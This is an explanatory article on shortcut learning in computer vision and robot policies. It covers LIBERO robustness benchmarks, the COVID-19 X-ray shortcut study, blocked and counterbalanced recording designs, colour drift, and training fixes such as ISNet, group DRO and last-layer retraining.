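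Such a result shows that the lamp matters, but not that the classifier has linked the lamp to a kind of wood. The new lamp may be unfamiliar to the classifier, or its glare may hide the grain. Swapping the two original lamps is more informative because the classifier has seen both, and only their pairing with the wood is new. The shampoo experiment did this with familiar phones in new pairings.

### Robot benchmarks built on LIBERO

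Simulators make these tests easy to run, because software can move a lamp and leave everything else in place. LIBERO is a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a bowl on a plate. Most developers use four suites of ten tasks each. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test scenes differ from the training scenes only in object position, by amounts too small to notice. The standard test therefore resembles a random split, and many policies succeed more than 95% of the time.

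When Zhou and colleagues moved the objects further, policies that had scored above 90% nearly always failed. The arm reached for the place where the object had been in training, even when the researchers removed the object. These movements show that the policies relied on a remembered position.

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) separately changed the camera, lighting, background, layout, robot's starting pose, instruction and image noise. They moved the camera up to twice as far away, shifted it around the scene by 15 to 75 degrees, or turned it by 2 to 10 degrees. The lighting changes affected colour, direction, highlights and shadows. After a first analysis of ten policies, they built a benchmark of 10,030 altered tasks.

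In the first analysis, the policy OpenVLA-OFT fell from 97.1% on the original tasks to 59.7% with a changed camera, 77.1% with a changed layout, 85.8% with changed lighting and 92.4% with a changed background. Another policy, UniVLA, fell from 95.2% to 4.3% with a changed camera. For several policies, adding unrelated objects lowered performance only slightly, but moving the target object lowered it much more.

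Robustness to lighting may come partly from a second camera on the robot's wrist, whose close-up view changes less. A version of OpenVLA-OFT without that camera scored 68.2% under changed lighting. Three policies with a wrist camera still succeeded in 43 to 67% of tasks when the other camera was blacked out.

Testing one change at a time cannot show how changes combine. If two changes each reduce a policy's success rate to 80% of its usual level, and their effects are independent, both together would reduce it to 64%. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT and found that success was consistently lower than it would be if the effects were independent.

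In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed only the robot's hardware and setup, in 11 ways and at five levels of severity. They checked that every condition could be solved, either by one of the tested policies or by a controller that knew about the change, so impossible tasks can't explain the failures. Across eight policies, average success fell from 93.2% without changes to 91.4% at the mildest level and 50.9% at the most severe. Moving the camera lowered success the most. Averaged over the five levels, it reduced success from 96.9% to 74.2% for π0.5, a strong policy, and from 83.8% to 11.6% for NORA, a weaker one.

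*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven policies under 22 separate changes at three levels. Success rates fell from 79–97% to 40–63%. Some of these losses are hard to interpret. For one policy, the mildest motion blur reduced the success rate by about a third and the strongest reduced it by no more than that, so something other than the blur itself may be responsible. Running the blur software with its strength set to zero would be a simple control.

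### Have newer policies closed the gap?

In simulation, newer policies have mostly closed the gap on lighting and background, but not on camera position and layout. The table gives success rates on LIBERO-Plus. The figures for π0 and OpenVLA-OFT come from Fei and colleagues, and those for π0.5 and InternVLA-A1.5 come from *ZimaBlue* (2026), which also introduces its own policy. *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) and *ΔWAM* (2026) describe two more policies. Except in the last row, the developers trained or fine-tuned each policy for the benchmark only on standard LIBERO scenes.

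| Policy | Camera | Lighting | Background | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 13.8% | 85.0% | 81.4% | 68.9% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 56.4% | 88.7% | 93.3% | 74.2% |
| π0.5 | 78.4% | 96.2% | 94.1% | 84.5% |
| InternVLA-A1.5 | 83.1% | 96.4% | 98.2% | 85.2% |
| MachEmbodied-U0 | 70.2% | 97.6% | 81.9% | 84.5% |
| ΔWAM | 60.9% | 86.8% | 94.1% | 58.4% |
| ZimaBlue | 58.1% | 98.0% | 91.5% | 86.1% |
| ZimaBlue, trained on varied scenes | 95.4% | 98.8% | 99.2% | 84.3% |

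MachEmbodied-U0 succeeds in 99.0% of standard LIBERO tasks, so the standard score does not reveal its trouble with camera changes. Training on varied scenes nearly removed ZimaBlue's camera problem but did not help with layout changes. The same software produced the training and test scenes, so the 95.4% score measures performance on kinds of change the policy had already seen in training.

Small differences in the table mean little. *ΔWAM* also lists a rerun of π0 that scored 61.0% with a changed camera instead of 13.8%, so the details of training or testing can matter as much as the choice of policy. Results also depend on the benchmark. In Chen and colleagues' tests, changing the brightness reduced π0.5's success rate to 76.8% of its usual level.

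Larger changes of layout remain difficult. On LIBERO-PRO, π0.5 succeeds in 20.8% of tasks with moved objects and under 1% of tasks with a new goal in a familiar scene. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) reports that a new policy trained only on LIBERO succeeds in about 57% of both. But on the two other kinds of change the paper tested, that policy scored 73.3% and 60.2%, compared with about 96% for π0.5. In *RageVLA* (2026), the success rate of a policy trained with every object in random positions falls far more slowly than π0.5's as objects move further away.

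Evidence from real robots is more limited. The ZimaBlue team ran four tasks ten times each under ordinary conditions and ten times each under altered ones. Successes fell from 35 to 23 out of 40. The altered conditions included glare and flashing lights in two tasks, a new tablecloth in two, and unfamiliar objects nearby in all four, so the result can't separate the effect of lighting from that of clutter. The *ΔWAM* team changed only the light. When π0.5 had to move ingredients, its average progress score fell from 0.73 to 0.53 under red light and to 0.10 under green light, but each figure comes from only three trials.

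### COVID-19 X-rays and cues that carry over

A good score on new data doesn't prove that a model avoids a shortcut, because the new data may contain the same cue. A well-known example is from the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, when many groups reported networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays. Several groups had taken their positive images from one source and their negative images from another, so a network could use any difference between the sources to predict the label.

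In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained a network on 408 positive X-rays, collected from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. No patient had images in both the training and test sets. The network did very well on held-out images but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. A network trained on the Spanish images also did much worse on the first collection, even though the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region.

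The team then tested other explanations for the fall. Simpler models did no better at new hospitals. Some Spanish patients had tested positive without visible signs in their X-rays, but the fall remained when the team counted as positive only images in which a radiologist had noted such signs.

The team then changed suspected cues directly. X-rays carry small markers for the left or right side, and the style of these markers differed between the sources. Exchanging the markers in one pair of images multiplied the network's predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million for the negative image and divided them by about 280 for the positive one. At most 4 of 1,000 exchanges of random patches had as large an effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they usually appeared in positive images, also raised the predicted odds.

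Some cues carried over to the new hospitals. The position of the patient differed between positive and negative images in both collections, and networks could also identify a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from hospitals they had not been trained on. The remaining half of the performance could therefore also depend partly on shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the performance came from real signs of disease. This is plausible, but they did not measure how much of the remaining half came from these cues.

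Later work found that the risk of shortcuts depends on how people assemble a collection. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports on networks trained to detect one kind of cue each. They detected sharpness and contrast cues in COVIDx, an early collection by computer scientists, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. One of these was BIMCV, the source of DeGrave and colleagues' Spanish positive images. The two findings are compatible, because DeGrave and colleagues took their negative images from a different collection, and markers or body position can be cues even when sharpness and contrast are not. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites a review from a year into the pandemic that found a lack of clinically viable models, and names shortcut learning as a major reason.

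A stable score can also mean that a model ignores the input that changed. In Fei and colleagues' tests, rewording the instructions had little effect on OpenVLA-OFT. But on one suite of tasks the model did about as well with no instruction, and it almost always failed when the instruction named a different object in the same scene. A test that changes something irrelevant therefore needs to be paired with one that changes the right answer.

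### Planning and reporting a shifted test

The intended use should determine which conditions to change and by how much. A classifier for one sawmill needs to be tested under that sawmill's lamps, while a phone app for carpenters needs to be tested on many phones and in many rooms. Calling a model "robust to camera movement" means little without a distance or an angle, given the difference between Cui and colleagues' mildest and most severe levels.

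The number of images can give a false sense of precision. If $n$ images come from sessions of $m$ images each, they are worth only about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent images, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the results of two images from the same session. With 1,000 images from ten sessions and $\rho = 0.3$, that is about 33 images. At 90% accuracy, the margin of error grows from about 2 points to about 10. Adding sessions helps much more than adding images to each session. *Homeward* handles the same problem by resampling its 40 tasks, rather than its individual episodes, when it calculates margins of error.

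Policies with similar averages can have opposite weaknesses. *Leap-VLA* (2026) describes a policy that scores 69.2% overall on LIBERO-Plus, close to OpenVLA-OFT's 69.6%. With a changed camera, it scores 77.2% to OpenVLA-OFT's 56.4%, but under changed lighting it scores 53.5% to OpenVLA-OFT's 88.7%. The policy in *X-World* (2026) has a higher average, 76.5%, but does worse than OpenVLA-OFT with a changed camera, a changed background or noisy images. Developers should therefore report the score for the worst condition beside the average. They should also report how many sessions that score is based on, since the lowest of many noisy scores is partly due to chance.

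Developers should not use the shifted test set to choose a model. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* lists selecting models and tuning thresholds on test data as a form of leakage. Suppose a developer tries 20 equally good models on the ten sessions above. Each score has a standard error of about 5 points, so if the errors were independent, the best score would be about 10 points too high on average. Models tend to fail on the same images, which reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. A developer who wants to select for robustness needs two shifted sets from different sessions, one for choosing the model and one for a single final test.

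## Should recording conditions be held fixed or varied?

Careful recording can prevent a shortcut that a shifted test could reveal only after a laboratory has collected its images and trained a model on them. The laboratory can hold the light, angle and background fixed, which removes them as cues and leaves less variation for the model to learn to ignore. Alternatively, it can vary them, which prepares the model for other conditions but takes more images and can create new links between condition and label.

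### Two lamps and 200 photographs

Suppose the veneer laboratory has 100 pieces of oak and 100 of beech, plans to photograph each piece once, and owns both the yellowish and the bluish lamp. The table compares three ways of using the lamps.

| Plan | Oak, yellowish / bluish | Beech, yellowish / bluish | Best rule that reads only the lamp | Information about the wood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90/10 | 90 / 10 | 10 / 90 | 90% | 0.53 bits |
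| Even | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 50% | 0 bits |
| One lamp | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 50% | 0 bits |

With equal numbers of oak and beech, the uncertainty about the wood is one bit. Under the 90/10 plan, knowing the lamp removes about half of it:

$$I = 1 + 0.9\log_2 0.9 + 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.53.$$

The even division and the single lamp protect equally well against the tint rule, but only the even division shows whether the classifier works under both lamps. The 90/10 plan hardly tests this, because a random fifth of the images set aside for testing would include only about two pieces of oak under the bluish lamp and two of beech under the yellowish one. Discarding images afterwards to get equal numbers of all four combinations would leave only 40 of the 200.

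The even division has drawbacks too. It provides only 50 pictures of each wood under each lamp, so if the classifier will only be used under the bluish lamp, half of the pictures show lighting it will never be used in. It also can't show how well the classifier would work under a third lamp.

### What fixing saves and what varying adds

Unwanted variation increases the number of images a laboratory needs. To measure the average difference between two woods with a given precision, that number must be proportional to the variance of the measurement. If changes in the light add as much variance as the wood itself has, the laboratory needs twice as many images. A neural network does more than compare averages, but it also needs examples to learn which differences to ignore.

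A model trained under one light has no examples from any other. Xing and colleagues therefore recommend that robot learning datasets fix the conditions that are unimportant or hard to vary, and systematically vary those the robot has to generalise across. They point out that the developers of two leading policies, π0.5 and Gemini Robotics, largely avoided the big pooled dataset and recorded data in this way instead. This is weak evidence for the recommendation, because those policies differ from others in many ways besides their data.

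Extra variety in recording conditions helps only if it is independent of the label. When the same team gave every simulated task its own camera angle, the variation depended on the label.

### Blocking, randomising and counterbalancing

Experimenters have standard ways to keep conditions independent of what they want to measure. NIST's *Randomized block designs*, a page in the US standards agency's statistics handbook, calls such conditions nuisance factors and gives the rule "Block what you can, randomize what you cannot."

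In the handbook's example, engineers want to compare four treatments of silicon wafers, with three wafers for each treatment. Furnace runs differ slightly, so giving each wafer its own run would add noise to every comparison. The engineers can instead put one wafer from each treatment into each of three runs and compare the wafers within each run. Making every treatment occur equally often in every run is called *blocking*.

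For images, the session takes the place of the furnace run and the class takes the place of the treatment. The veneer laboratory could record its 200 pictures like this:

| Session | Lamp | Operator | Oak | Beech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yellowish | A | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | bluish | A | 25 | 25 |
| 3 | yellowish | B | 25 | 25 |
| 4 | bluish | B | 25 | 25 |

Every session contains both woods in equal numbers, so neither the session nor anything that stays constant within it can predict the wood. The plan also *counterbalances* the operators by having each work once with each lamp. If two pieces lie side by side on the table, oak should also be on the left as often as on the right.

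Within a session, the order of recording matters because conditions can drift. Suppose the lamp dims a little with each picture. In the order oak, beech, oak, beech, the average position is 2 for oak and 3 for beech, so the beech pictures are slightly darker on average. In the order oak, beech, beech, oak, both average 2.5, so a steady drift affects both woods equally on average. A random order balances the woods only approximately, but it also protects against unforeseen changes.

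Randomising works poorly with few units. If the laboratory records two sessions of oak and two of beech and tosses a coin for the lamp in each session, the lamp has a one in eight chance of separating the woods perfectly. If it tosses a coin for each of the 200 pieces instead, the best rule based only on the lamp will classify about 53% of them correctly on average.

The word "block" can be confusing, because in some brain research a block design means showing all the stimuli of one class together. *Object classification from randomized EEG trials* (2020) criticises a study that used this design to record electrical brain activity while people looked at pictures. The signal changes slowly over time whatever is on the screen, so a classifier could identify the class from the time of the recording. When the critics repeated the experiment with the classes in random order, accuracy fell to chance.

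The criticised team replied in *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (2020) that the critics' sessions had weakened the brain responses because they were too long and lacked breaks. The drop therefore has two possible explanations. The objection hardly applies to photographs of veneer, because a piece of wood looks the same whatever the camera recorded before it.

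### What blocking leaves behind

*RxRx1* (Sypetkowski, Rezanejad and colleagues, 2023) describes a large collection that follows most of these rules. It contains 125,510 microscope images of human cells under 1,138 genetic treatments. The company Recursion repeated the experiment in 51 batches at least a week apart. It planned to include every treatment in every batch and randomize its position on the plates each time, so the batch hardly predicts the treatment.

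A standard network identified 91.1% of treatments correctly when its training data included other images from the same batches, but only 75.1% in new batches. Blocking had removed the link between batch and label, but images still looked different from batch to batch. The furnace engineers know which run each wafer came from and can subtract that run's average, whereas an ordinary classifier receives one image at a time and has no average to subtract.

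The randomisation was also incomplete. For practical reasons, 1,108 of the treatments stayed in four groups of 277, and each group always shared a plate. Identifying the group on a plate therefore rules out three quarters of the 1,108 treatments. A team at the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health used this in a public challenge. Its network was right 65 to 75% of the time when choosing among all 1,108, and the grouping helped raise this to about 90%.

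Full blocking is often impossible in field work. For example, a visit to one of PlantVillage's single-disease trials could not supply every class. Partial overlap may still help. In their robot experiment, Xing and colleagues used demonstrations of a third object from both cameras. They call this object a "bridge" because it connected two sets of recordings that otherwise had nothing in common. Healthy leaves photographed on every visit, on the same paper as the diseased ones, might connect the visits in a leaf collection in the same way. The robot experiment was small, so a team should test such a bridge before relying on it.

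### How a fixed setup drifts

Recording conditions can change even when nobody adjusts the setup. Arevalo (2024) lists unintended changes in lamp intensity among the causes of differences between batches in a single laboratory. Berry, Fahlgren and colleagues (2018), in *An automated, high-throughput method for standardizing image color profiles*, reported such a change in a facility that moves plants through a closed imaging cabinet. Over 11 days they took about 24,000 pictures of sorghum, each with a card of 24 standard colours in view. They compared each card with the one in a picture taken at noon on the first day and found that the pictures taken at night were darker.

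Daylight might have leaked in through the vents, or the room's temperature might have affected the cabinet's fluorescent lamps. Covering the vents changed the colours far too little to explain the darkest pictures. The team then let the room cycle between 32 °C by day and 22 °C by night, and held it at 32 °C for the following day. The colours shifted with the temperature, most strongly below 28 °C, and were stable while the temperature was held constant.

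This drift darkened the pictures and caused masks made with fixed colour thresholds to include parts of the background at night. It also made a real difference in hue between plants with plenty of nitrogen and plants with little hard to see in the night pictures. If the facility had photographed one of these groups only at night, darkness would have become a cue as well.

The colour card made a correction possible. For each colour channel, the software fits a formula such as

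$$R' = \sum_{c\in\{R,G,B\}} \left(\alpha_c\,c + \beta_c\,c^2 + \gamma_c\,c^3\right),$$

where $R$, $G$ and $B$ are a pixel's original red, green and blue values and $R'$ is its corrected red value. It chooses the nine coefficients that bring the card's 24 colours as close as possible to those in the reference picture, then applies the formula to every pixel. After correction, the nitrogen groups were also clearly separate at night. Like other colour edits, though, the formula cannot undo the shading from a lamp that has moved.

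The colour cards need checking too. In the greenhouse described in *Greenotyper*, the laminated cards reflected daylight and ultraviolet light faded their colours, so the colour correction drifted. A card can also become a shortcut, as coloured patches did in the skin-lesion collection because they appeared only beside benign lesions. The laboratory should therefore put the card in every picture and crop it out before training.

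Automatic exposure can create a cue even under a steady lamp. Suppose a piece of wood fills half of the picture and a table that reflects 30% of the light fills the other half. The average reflectance is 25% with a dark wood that reflects 20%, and 35% with a pale wood that reflects 40%. A camera that keeps the average brightness of the picture constant gives the dark wood 1.4 times as much exposure, so the same table looks 1.4 times as bright beside it. The brightness of the table then predicts the wood. Locking the exposure prevents this, and locking the white balance prevents the same problem with colour.

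A small mark on the table makes a moved tripod easier to detect, because the mark should fall on the same pixels in every picture. A sudden jump in the mark's position shows when someone knocked the camera. A log of the time, temperature, operator and settings helps to find the cause of such changes. Berry and colleagues noticed the nightly pattern because they knew when each picture was taken. The developer can later use the same log to make a grouped split.

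### When the same rig will do the work

Fixed conditions are enough if the finished system will use the same camera, lamp and position, and if whatever still varies is independent of the label. Factory inspection often meets the first requirement but can easily fail the second. For example, staff might save up rare defective parts and photograph them all in one afternoon, but photograph normal parts throughout the month. A model can then identify the defects from traces of that afternoon in the images, even though the rig never changed.

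Some inspection software learns only from normal items and flags anything unusual. Its training data contains a single class, so lighting cannot serve as a cue for telling classes apart, but new lighting can still make normal items look unusual or hide a defect. *SuperADD* (Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026) reports results on MVTec AD 2, a dataset of eight kinds of object, including cans, fabric and walnuts. One test set has the same lighting as the training images, and another shows the same scenes under a mixture of familiar and new lighting.

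The team's method scored 57.4 out of 100 for marking defective pixels under the familiar lighting and 54.4 under the mixture. An older method, EfficientAD, fell from 15.4 to 8.0. The drop also varied by object. The team's method fell from 11.6 to 0.4 on cans but barely changed on sheet metal, which is also shiny. Because the mixture includes familiar lighting, these figures probably understate the loss under new lighting alone.

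*Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) reports results by lighting condition for two versions of another program. Overexposure changed the scores by about one point at most. Another lighting change lowered the score for locating defects by 4.3 points in one version and 9.3 in the other. These figures come from one training run and few images, but they suggest that a factory should find out which changes affect its system before paying to prevent them all.

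*WebSerial Vision Training for Microcontrollers* (Ellis, 2026) makes the most direct case for fixed conditions. It recommends deliberately overfitting small classifiers to one object, one kind of lighting and one position. Ellis trained a tiny network to tell apart a cup, a pen and an empty scene on a $15 to $40 camera board, using about 30 images per class. Across five runs with fresh images, the network averaged 95.6% on held-back images. In live use, it averaged 98% for the cup, 87% for the empty scene and 83% for the pen.

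With three held-back images per class, one mistake lowers the score by 11 percentage points, so the 95.6% is a rough figure. Ellis attributes the gap to small changes in distance, angle and light, and recommends more varied training images to close it. Even a device meant for one place may therefore need some variety in its training images, because its conditions are rarely as constant as they seem. Ellis also writes that 60 images from the exact conditions of use work better than 200 varied images taken in other conditions, but reports no experiment that compares the two. If confirmed, this would support matching the conditions of use, but would not show whether a varied set that includes those conditions does any harm.

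### Taking the laboratory's view to a warehouse

Developers can also try to reproduce the laboratory's setup at a new site. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) did this at Amazon in *Enhancing Computer Vision Model Generalization in Warehouse Facilities*, a study of the forks that move goods in and out of lifts. They trained three detectors in a laboratory to find the parts of a fork, and a simple rule flagged damage based on the spacing of the parts. At a working warehouse, they placed the camera to match the laboratory's view as closely as they could. The software took a picture whenever a fork passed through a marked area, so that the fork appeared in a position similar to those in the training images.

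In the laboratory, the three detectors scored between 94.9% and 96.1% for finding the parts. On 1,089 warehouse pictures, their accuracy in judging the forks was 93.39%, 63.36% and 3.21%, so similar views were enough for only one of them. Liu and colleagues credit that detector's transformer architecture, but it was the only transformer tested, so other differences between the detectors could also explain the result.

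For each detector, accuracy and the false alarm rate add up to 100%, which suggests that every fork in the test was normal. If so, a program that never raised an alarm would have scored 100%. The test measures how often the detectors raise false alarms, but not whether they would detect a damaged fork. The pictures also show only 20 forks, all in a single lift.

At another warehouse, wires prevented the team from mounting the camera near the floor, and a fisheye lens left parts of the fork hidden. The team estimated that covering the varied backgrounds in these views would take more than 100,000 training images. Copying the camera view saves a great deal of data, but it may not be possible in every building.

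### More places or more plants?

A team that needs variety still has to choose what to vary. Kamangir, Berlingeri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Synthetic Data Overcome the Generalization Limits*, studied this choice for breeding cowpea, a legume. A rover photographed many genetic lines of cowpea at two Californian sites, Davis and Kearney, in 2022 and 2023. The researchers trained detectors to find flowers and pods, then tested them on lines, years or sites missing from the training data. The scores, out of 100, rise as a detector finds more flowers or pods and fall with false detections. Where the table gives two scores, there is one for each year or site left out of training.

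| New in the test | Flowers | Pods |
|---|---|---|
| No new line, year or site | 76.3 | 65.1 |
| Genetic lines | 74.6 | 64.0 |
| Year | 64.5 and 65.7 | 50.2 and 51.6 |
| Site | 51.7 and 67.3 | 48.2 and 51.3 |

New lines hardly affected performance, while new years and sites lowered it by 9 to 25 points. Kamangir and colleagues conclude that breeders who can label only a limited number of images should add sites and years before they add lines. The same type of rover and cameras recorded all the images, so a change of camera model can't explain the drops. Differences in light, soil, plant density and growth could all contribute.

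The comparison is lopsided, however, because holding back some lines still leaves many others in the training data, whereas holding back one of two sites leaves only one. The results support adding a second site before adding another line to a collection that already has dozens. They don't show that lines matter less in general, and a detector trained on one line at many sites might do badly on new lines. The team also didn't compare adding sites with adding lines under the same labelling budget.

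A few images from the new place can help a lot. The team rendered 1,000 artificial cowpea images for each task and adjusted their noise, colour and compression to resemble real photographs. Training on these and five labelled photographs from Kearney gave a flower score of 51.8 there, compared with 51.7 for training on the real photographs from Davis. The approach worked less well for a new year. For pods in 2022, the best score with ten labelled photographs was 35.2, compared with 50.2 for training on the real photographs from 2023.

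## Which training methods reduce reliance on recording cues?

A developer who inherits a dataset in which the lighting, camera or table correlates with the label can't change how it was recorded, but can still change how the model trains. Which method to use depends on whether the developer knows where the object is in each image, the recording condition of each image, or neither.

### Swapping or removing the background

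If masks show where the objects are, software can cut out each object and paste it onto the background of a randomly chosen image. The background is then unrelated to the label, so using it no longer helps the network during training. The pasted edges don't reveal the label either, because images of every class have them.

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, trained a network on images with random backgrounds, using nine broad ImageNet classes such as dogs, insects and vehicles. The network classified only about 15% of images correctly from the background alone, compared with 11% for guessing. On test images with random backgrounds, it was 17.3 percentage points more accurate than a network trained on the original images. The advantage grew to 22.3 points when every test background came from a wrong class.

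The same network did worse on unaltered images. The background of an ordinary photograph is often informative, and the team estimates that ordinary networks needed the background to classify about 35% of the test images correctly. A laboratory table has no lasting link with the object on it, so ignoring the table should reduce accuracy only slightly. Newer work such as *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) aims to automate the procedure.

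Another method is to train the model with a separate class for backgrounds. *WS$^2$* (2025) describes a waste-sorting classifier that had to distinguish images taken before unwanted objects were removed from images taken afterward. Because of the lighting, the classifier relied on the background instead of the objects. The team masked the background in both sets and added a third class that contained only backgrounds.

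Many developers segment images before classifying them. One network finds the object, software erases everything else, and another network classifies what remains. The mask can reveal the label, and the finished system needs both networks. Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli (2024), in *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias*, built such a system for chest X-rays. When they removed the segmentation step from the trained system, its macro-F1 fell from 0.645 to 0.217.

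### Penalising attention to the background

Bassi and colleagues propose ISNet (implicit segmentation neural network), which needs masks only during training. Training produces a heat map for each image and penalises any influence from outside the object.

The heat maps come from *layer-wise relevance propagation*, which starts from the score for one class and divides it among the inputs, layer by layer. If unit $j$ has output $a_j$ and feeds into unit $k$ with weight $w_{jk}$, its share of the relevance is

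$$R_j=\sum_k \frac{w_{jk}\,a_j}{z_k+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_k)}\,R_k,$$

where $z_k$ is the total input to unit $k$, $R_k$ is that unit's relevance, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that reduces noise. Suppose the wood adds 1 to the score for oak and the table adds 3. The table then gets about three quarters of the relevance.

The software takes the absolute value of every point on the map, divides by the average inside the object, and sets the object's own area to zero. It then combines the remaining values into one number $r$, giving extra weight to the strongest spots so that a small but influential marker still counts. With the usual settings, the penalty works out as $\ln(1+r)$. It is zero when the background has no influence and 0.69 when $r=1$. The full training loss is

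$$L=(1-P)\,L_{\text{class}}+P\,L_{\text{map}},$$

where $L_{\text{class}}$ measures classification errors and $P$ sets the balance. $L_{\text{map}}$ includes the background penalty and a term that keeps the relevance inside the object within a normal range.

If ISNet penalised only the map for the correct class, the network could still use the table to lower the score for beech instead of raising the score for oak. ISNet therefore needs a map for every class, which slows training as the number of classes grows. The trained network runs as fast as an ordinary one.

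To test the method, the team added a square, triangle or circle to the background of each training image to indicate its class. They then tested the networks on images with the same shapes, with no shapes, and with the shapes assigned to the wrong classes. The scores are macro-F1.

| Images | Network | Same shapes | No shapes | Wrong shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs, three breeds | Ordinary | 0.926 | 0.419 | 0.071 |
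| | Segment, then classify | 0.519 | 0.519 | 0.518 |
| | ISNet | 0.548 | 0.553 | 0.548 |
| Chest X-rays | Ordinary | 0.775 | 0.434 | 0.195 |
| | Segment, then classify | 0.618 | 0.619 | 0.618 |
| | ISNet | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.775 |
| Faces, three attributes | Ordinary | 0.974 | 0.641 | 0.398 |
| | Segment, then classify | 0.794 | 0.794 | 0.794 |
| | ISNet | 0.807 | 0.807 | 0.807 |

ISNet's scores hardly change with the shapes. It scores low on dogs because the task is hard and has only 501 images. Even an ordinary network trained without shapes reached only 0.556.

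The choice of heat map was critical. A rival method that penalised the background in Grad-CAM maps saw its score fall from 0.935 to 0.100 on the dogs. According to Bassi and colleagues, such training can produce maps with a clean background while the background still influences the model's answer. ISNet's own clean heat maps are therefore weak evidence that it works, and the test with wrong shapes is much stronger evidence.

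The team also trained networks on X-rays from several sources to tell COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal cases apart, then tested them on images from other hospitals. The ordinary network had a macro-F1 of 0.546, the segment-then-classify system 0.645 and ISNet 0.773. In a similar test on tuberculosis, the ordinary network scored above 0.985 on new images from the training sources, slightly better than ISNet's 0.974. On outside images, the ordinary network fell to 0.566 and ISNet to 0.738.

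Bassi and colleagues suggest that the segment-then-classify system may have learned rules based on the outline of the lungs. Its segmentation network may also have made more mistakes on unfamiliar X-rays, and such mistakes would not affect ISNet.

ISNet cannot help when the cue lies on the object, because its penalty ignores everything inside the mask. In the veneer photographs, it would stop the network from using the tint of the table but not the same tint on the wood. Swapping backgrounds and segmenting the object first have the same limit. So does *CAMAL* (2026), which rewards attention inside the mask as well as penalising attention outside it.

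All these methods depend on good masks. *From Attribution to Action* (2025) disturbed everything outside the mask and found that trained classifiers performed better with masks made for the task than with masks from a general-purpose segmentation model. The task-specific masks aren't necessarily safer, however, because a mask chosen to help a classifier might preserve an unintended cue that the classifier uses.

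### Training for the worst group

If the developer knows the recording condition of each image, they can use a method that applies wherever the cue appears in the image, including on the object. The developer divides the images into groups by label and cue. The veneer collection would have four groups, because it has two labels (oak and beech) and two cues (the yellowish and the bluish lamp).

*Group distributionally robust optimisation*, or group DRO, then replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

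$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta;x,y)\big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $P_g$ for the images $x$ and labels $y$ in group $g$, and $\ell$ for the loss on one image. During training, groups with a high loss get more weight.

Suppose the yellowish lamp lit 90% of the oak and 10% of the beech, and the grain is misleading for 20% of the pieces in every group. A rule based on tint is then wrong for 10% of all pieces and a rule based on grain for 20%, so ordinary training favours the tint. But the tint rule misclassifies every piece of oak under the bluish lamp, while the grain rule is wrong for only 20% of any group. Group DRO minimises the loss in the worst group, so it favours the grain.

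Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that this fails if the network can fit every training image. The loss is then close to zero for every group, which leaves almost no difference between groups to balance. In Waterbirds, only 56 of 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land, few enough for a network to memorise.

| Training | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
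|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60.0% | 41.1% |
| Group DRO | 76.9% | 41.1% |
| Group DRO, strong penalty on large weights | 84.6% | 86.7% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 86.0% | 88.3% |

The CelebA task is to recognise blond hair, and gender is the unintended cue. Ordinary training did not benefit from early stopping in the same way. On Waterbirds, an ordinarily trained model that was stopped early classified only 6.7% of images correctly in the group where it did worst.

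Wrong labels are another weakness. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that a group with many wrong labels will either keep a high loss or cause the network to memorise the errors. If one annotator carelessly labels the images taken under one lamp, those errors could therefore skew the whole training procedure.

### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, propose a method that needs less computation. They train a network in the ordinary way, then replace its last layer and keep everything else fixed. They train the new layer on a small set with equal numbers of images in every group, which amounts to fitting a logistic regression to features the network has already learned. They repeat this with ten random balanced sets and average the results.

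On Waterbirds, this raised accuracy on the worst group from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. On CelebA, accuracy on the worst group rose from 46.9% to 88.3%.

The method works only if the network has learned the intended pattern along with the cue. To check this, the team trained a network on images in which the background always matched the bird. It classified 38.4% of the worst group correctly on ordinary test images, but about 94% when the team replaced the background with grey. The network had learned to recognise the birds, but its last layer gave the background too much weight. Earlier training on ImageNet probably helped it learn to recognise them.

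Networks without that head start had more trouble. Kirichenko and colleagues trained some on pairs of pictures, with an easy digit above and a harder picture below. When the digit always matched the label, retraining the last layer recovered the harder feature for digits and clothing, but not as well for telling cars from trucks. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested the method on medical data and found that it can help the worst-performing group but leaves the network susceptible to the cue.

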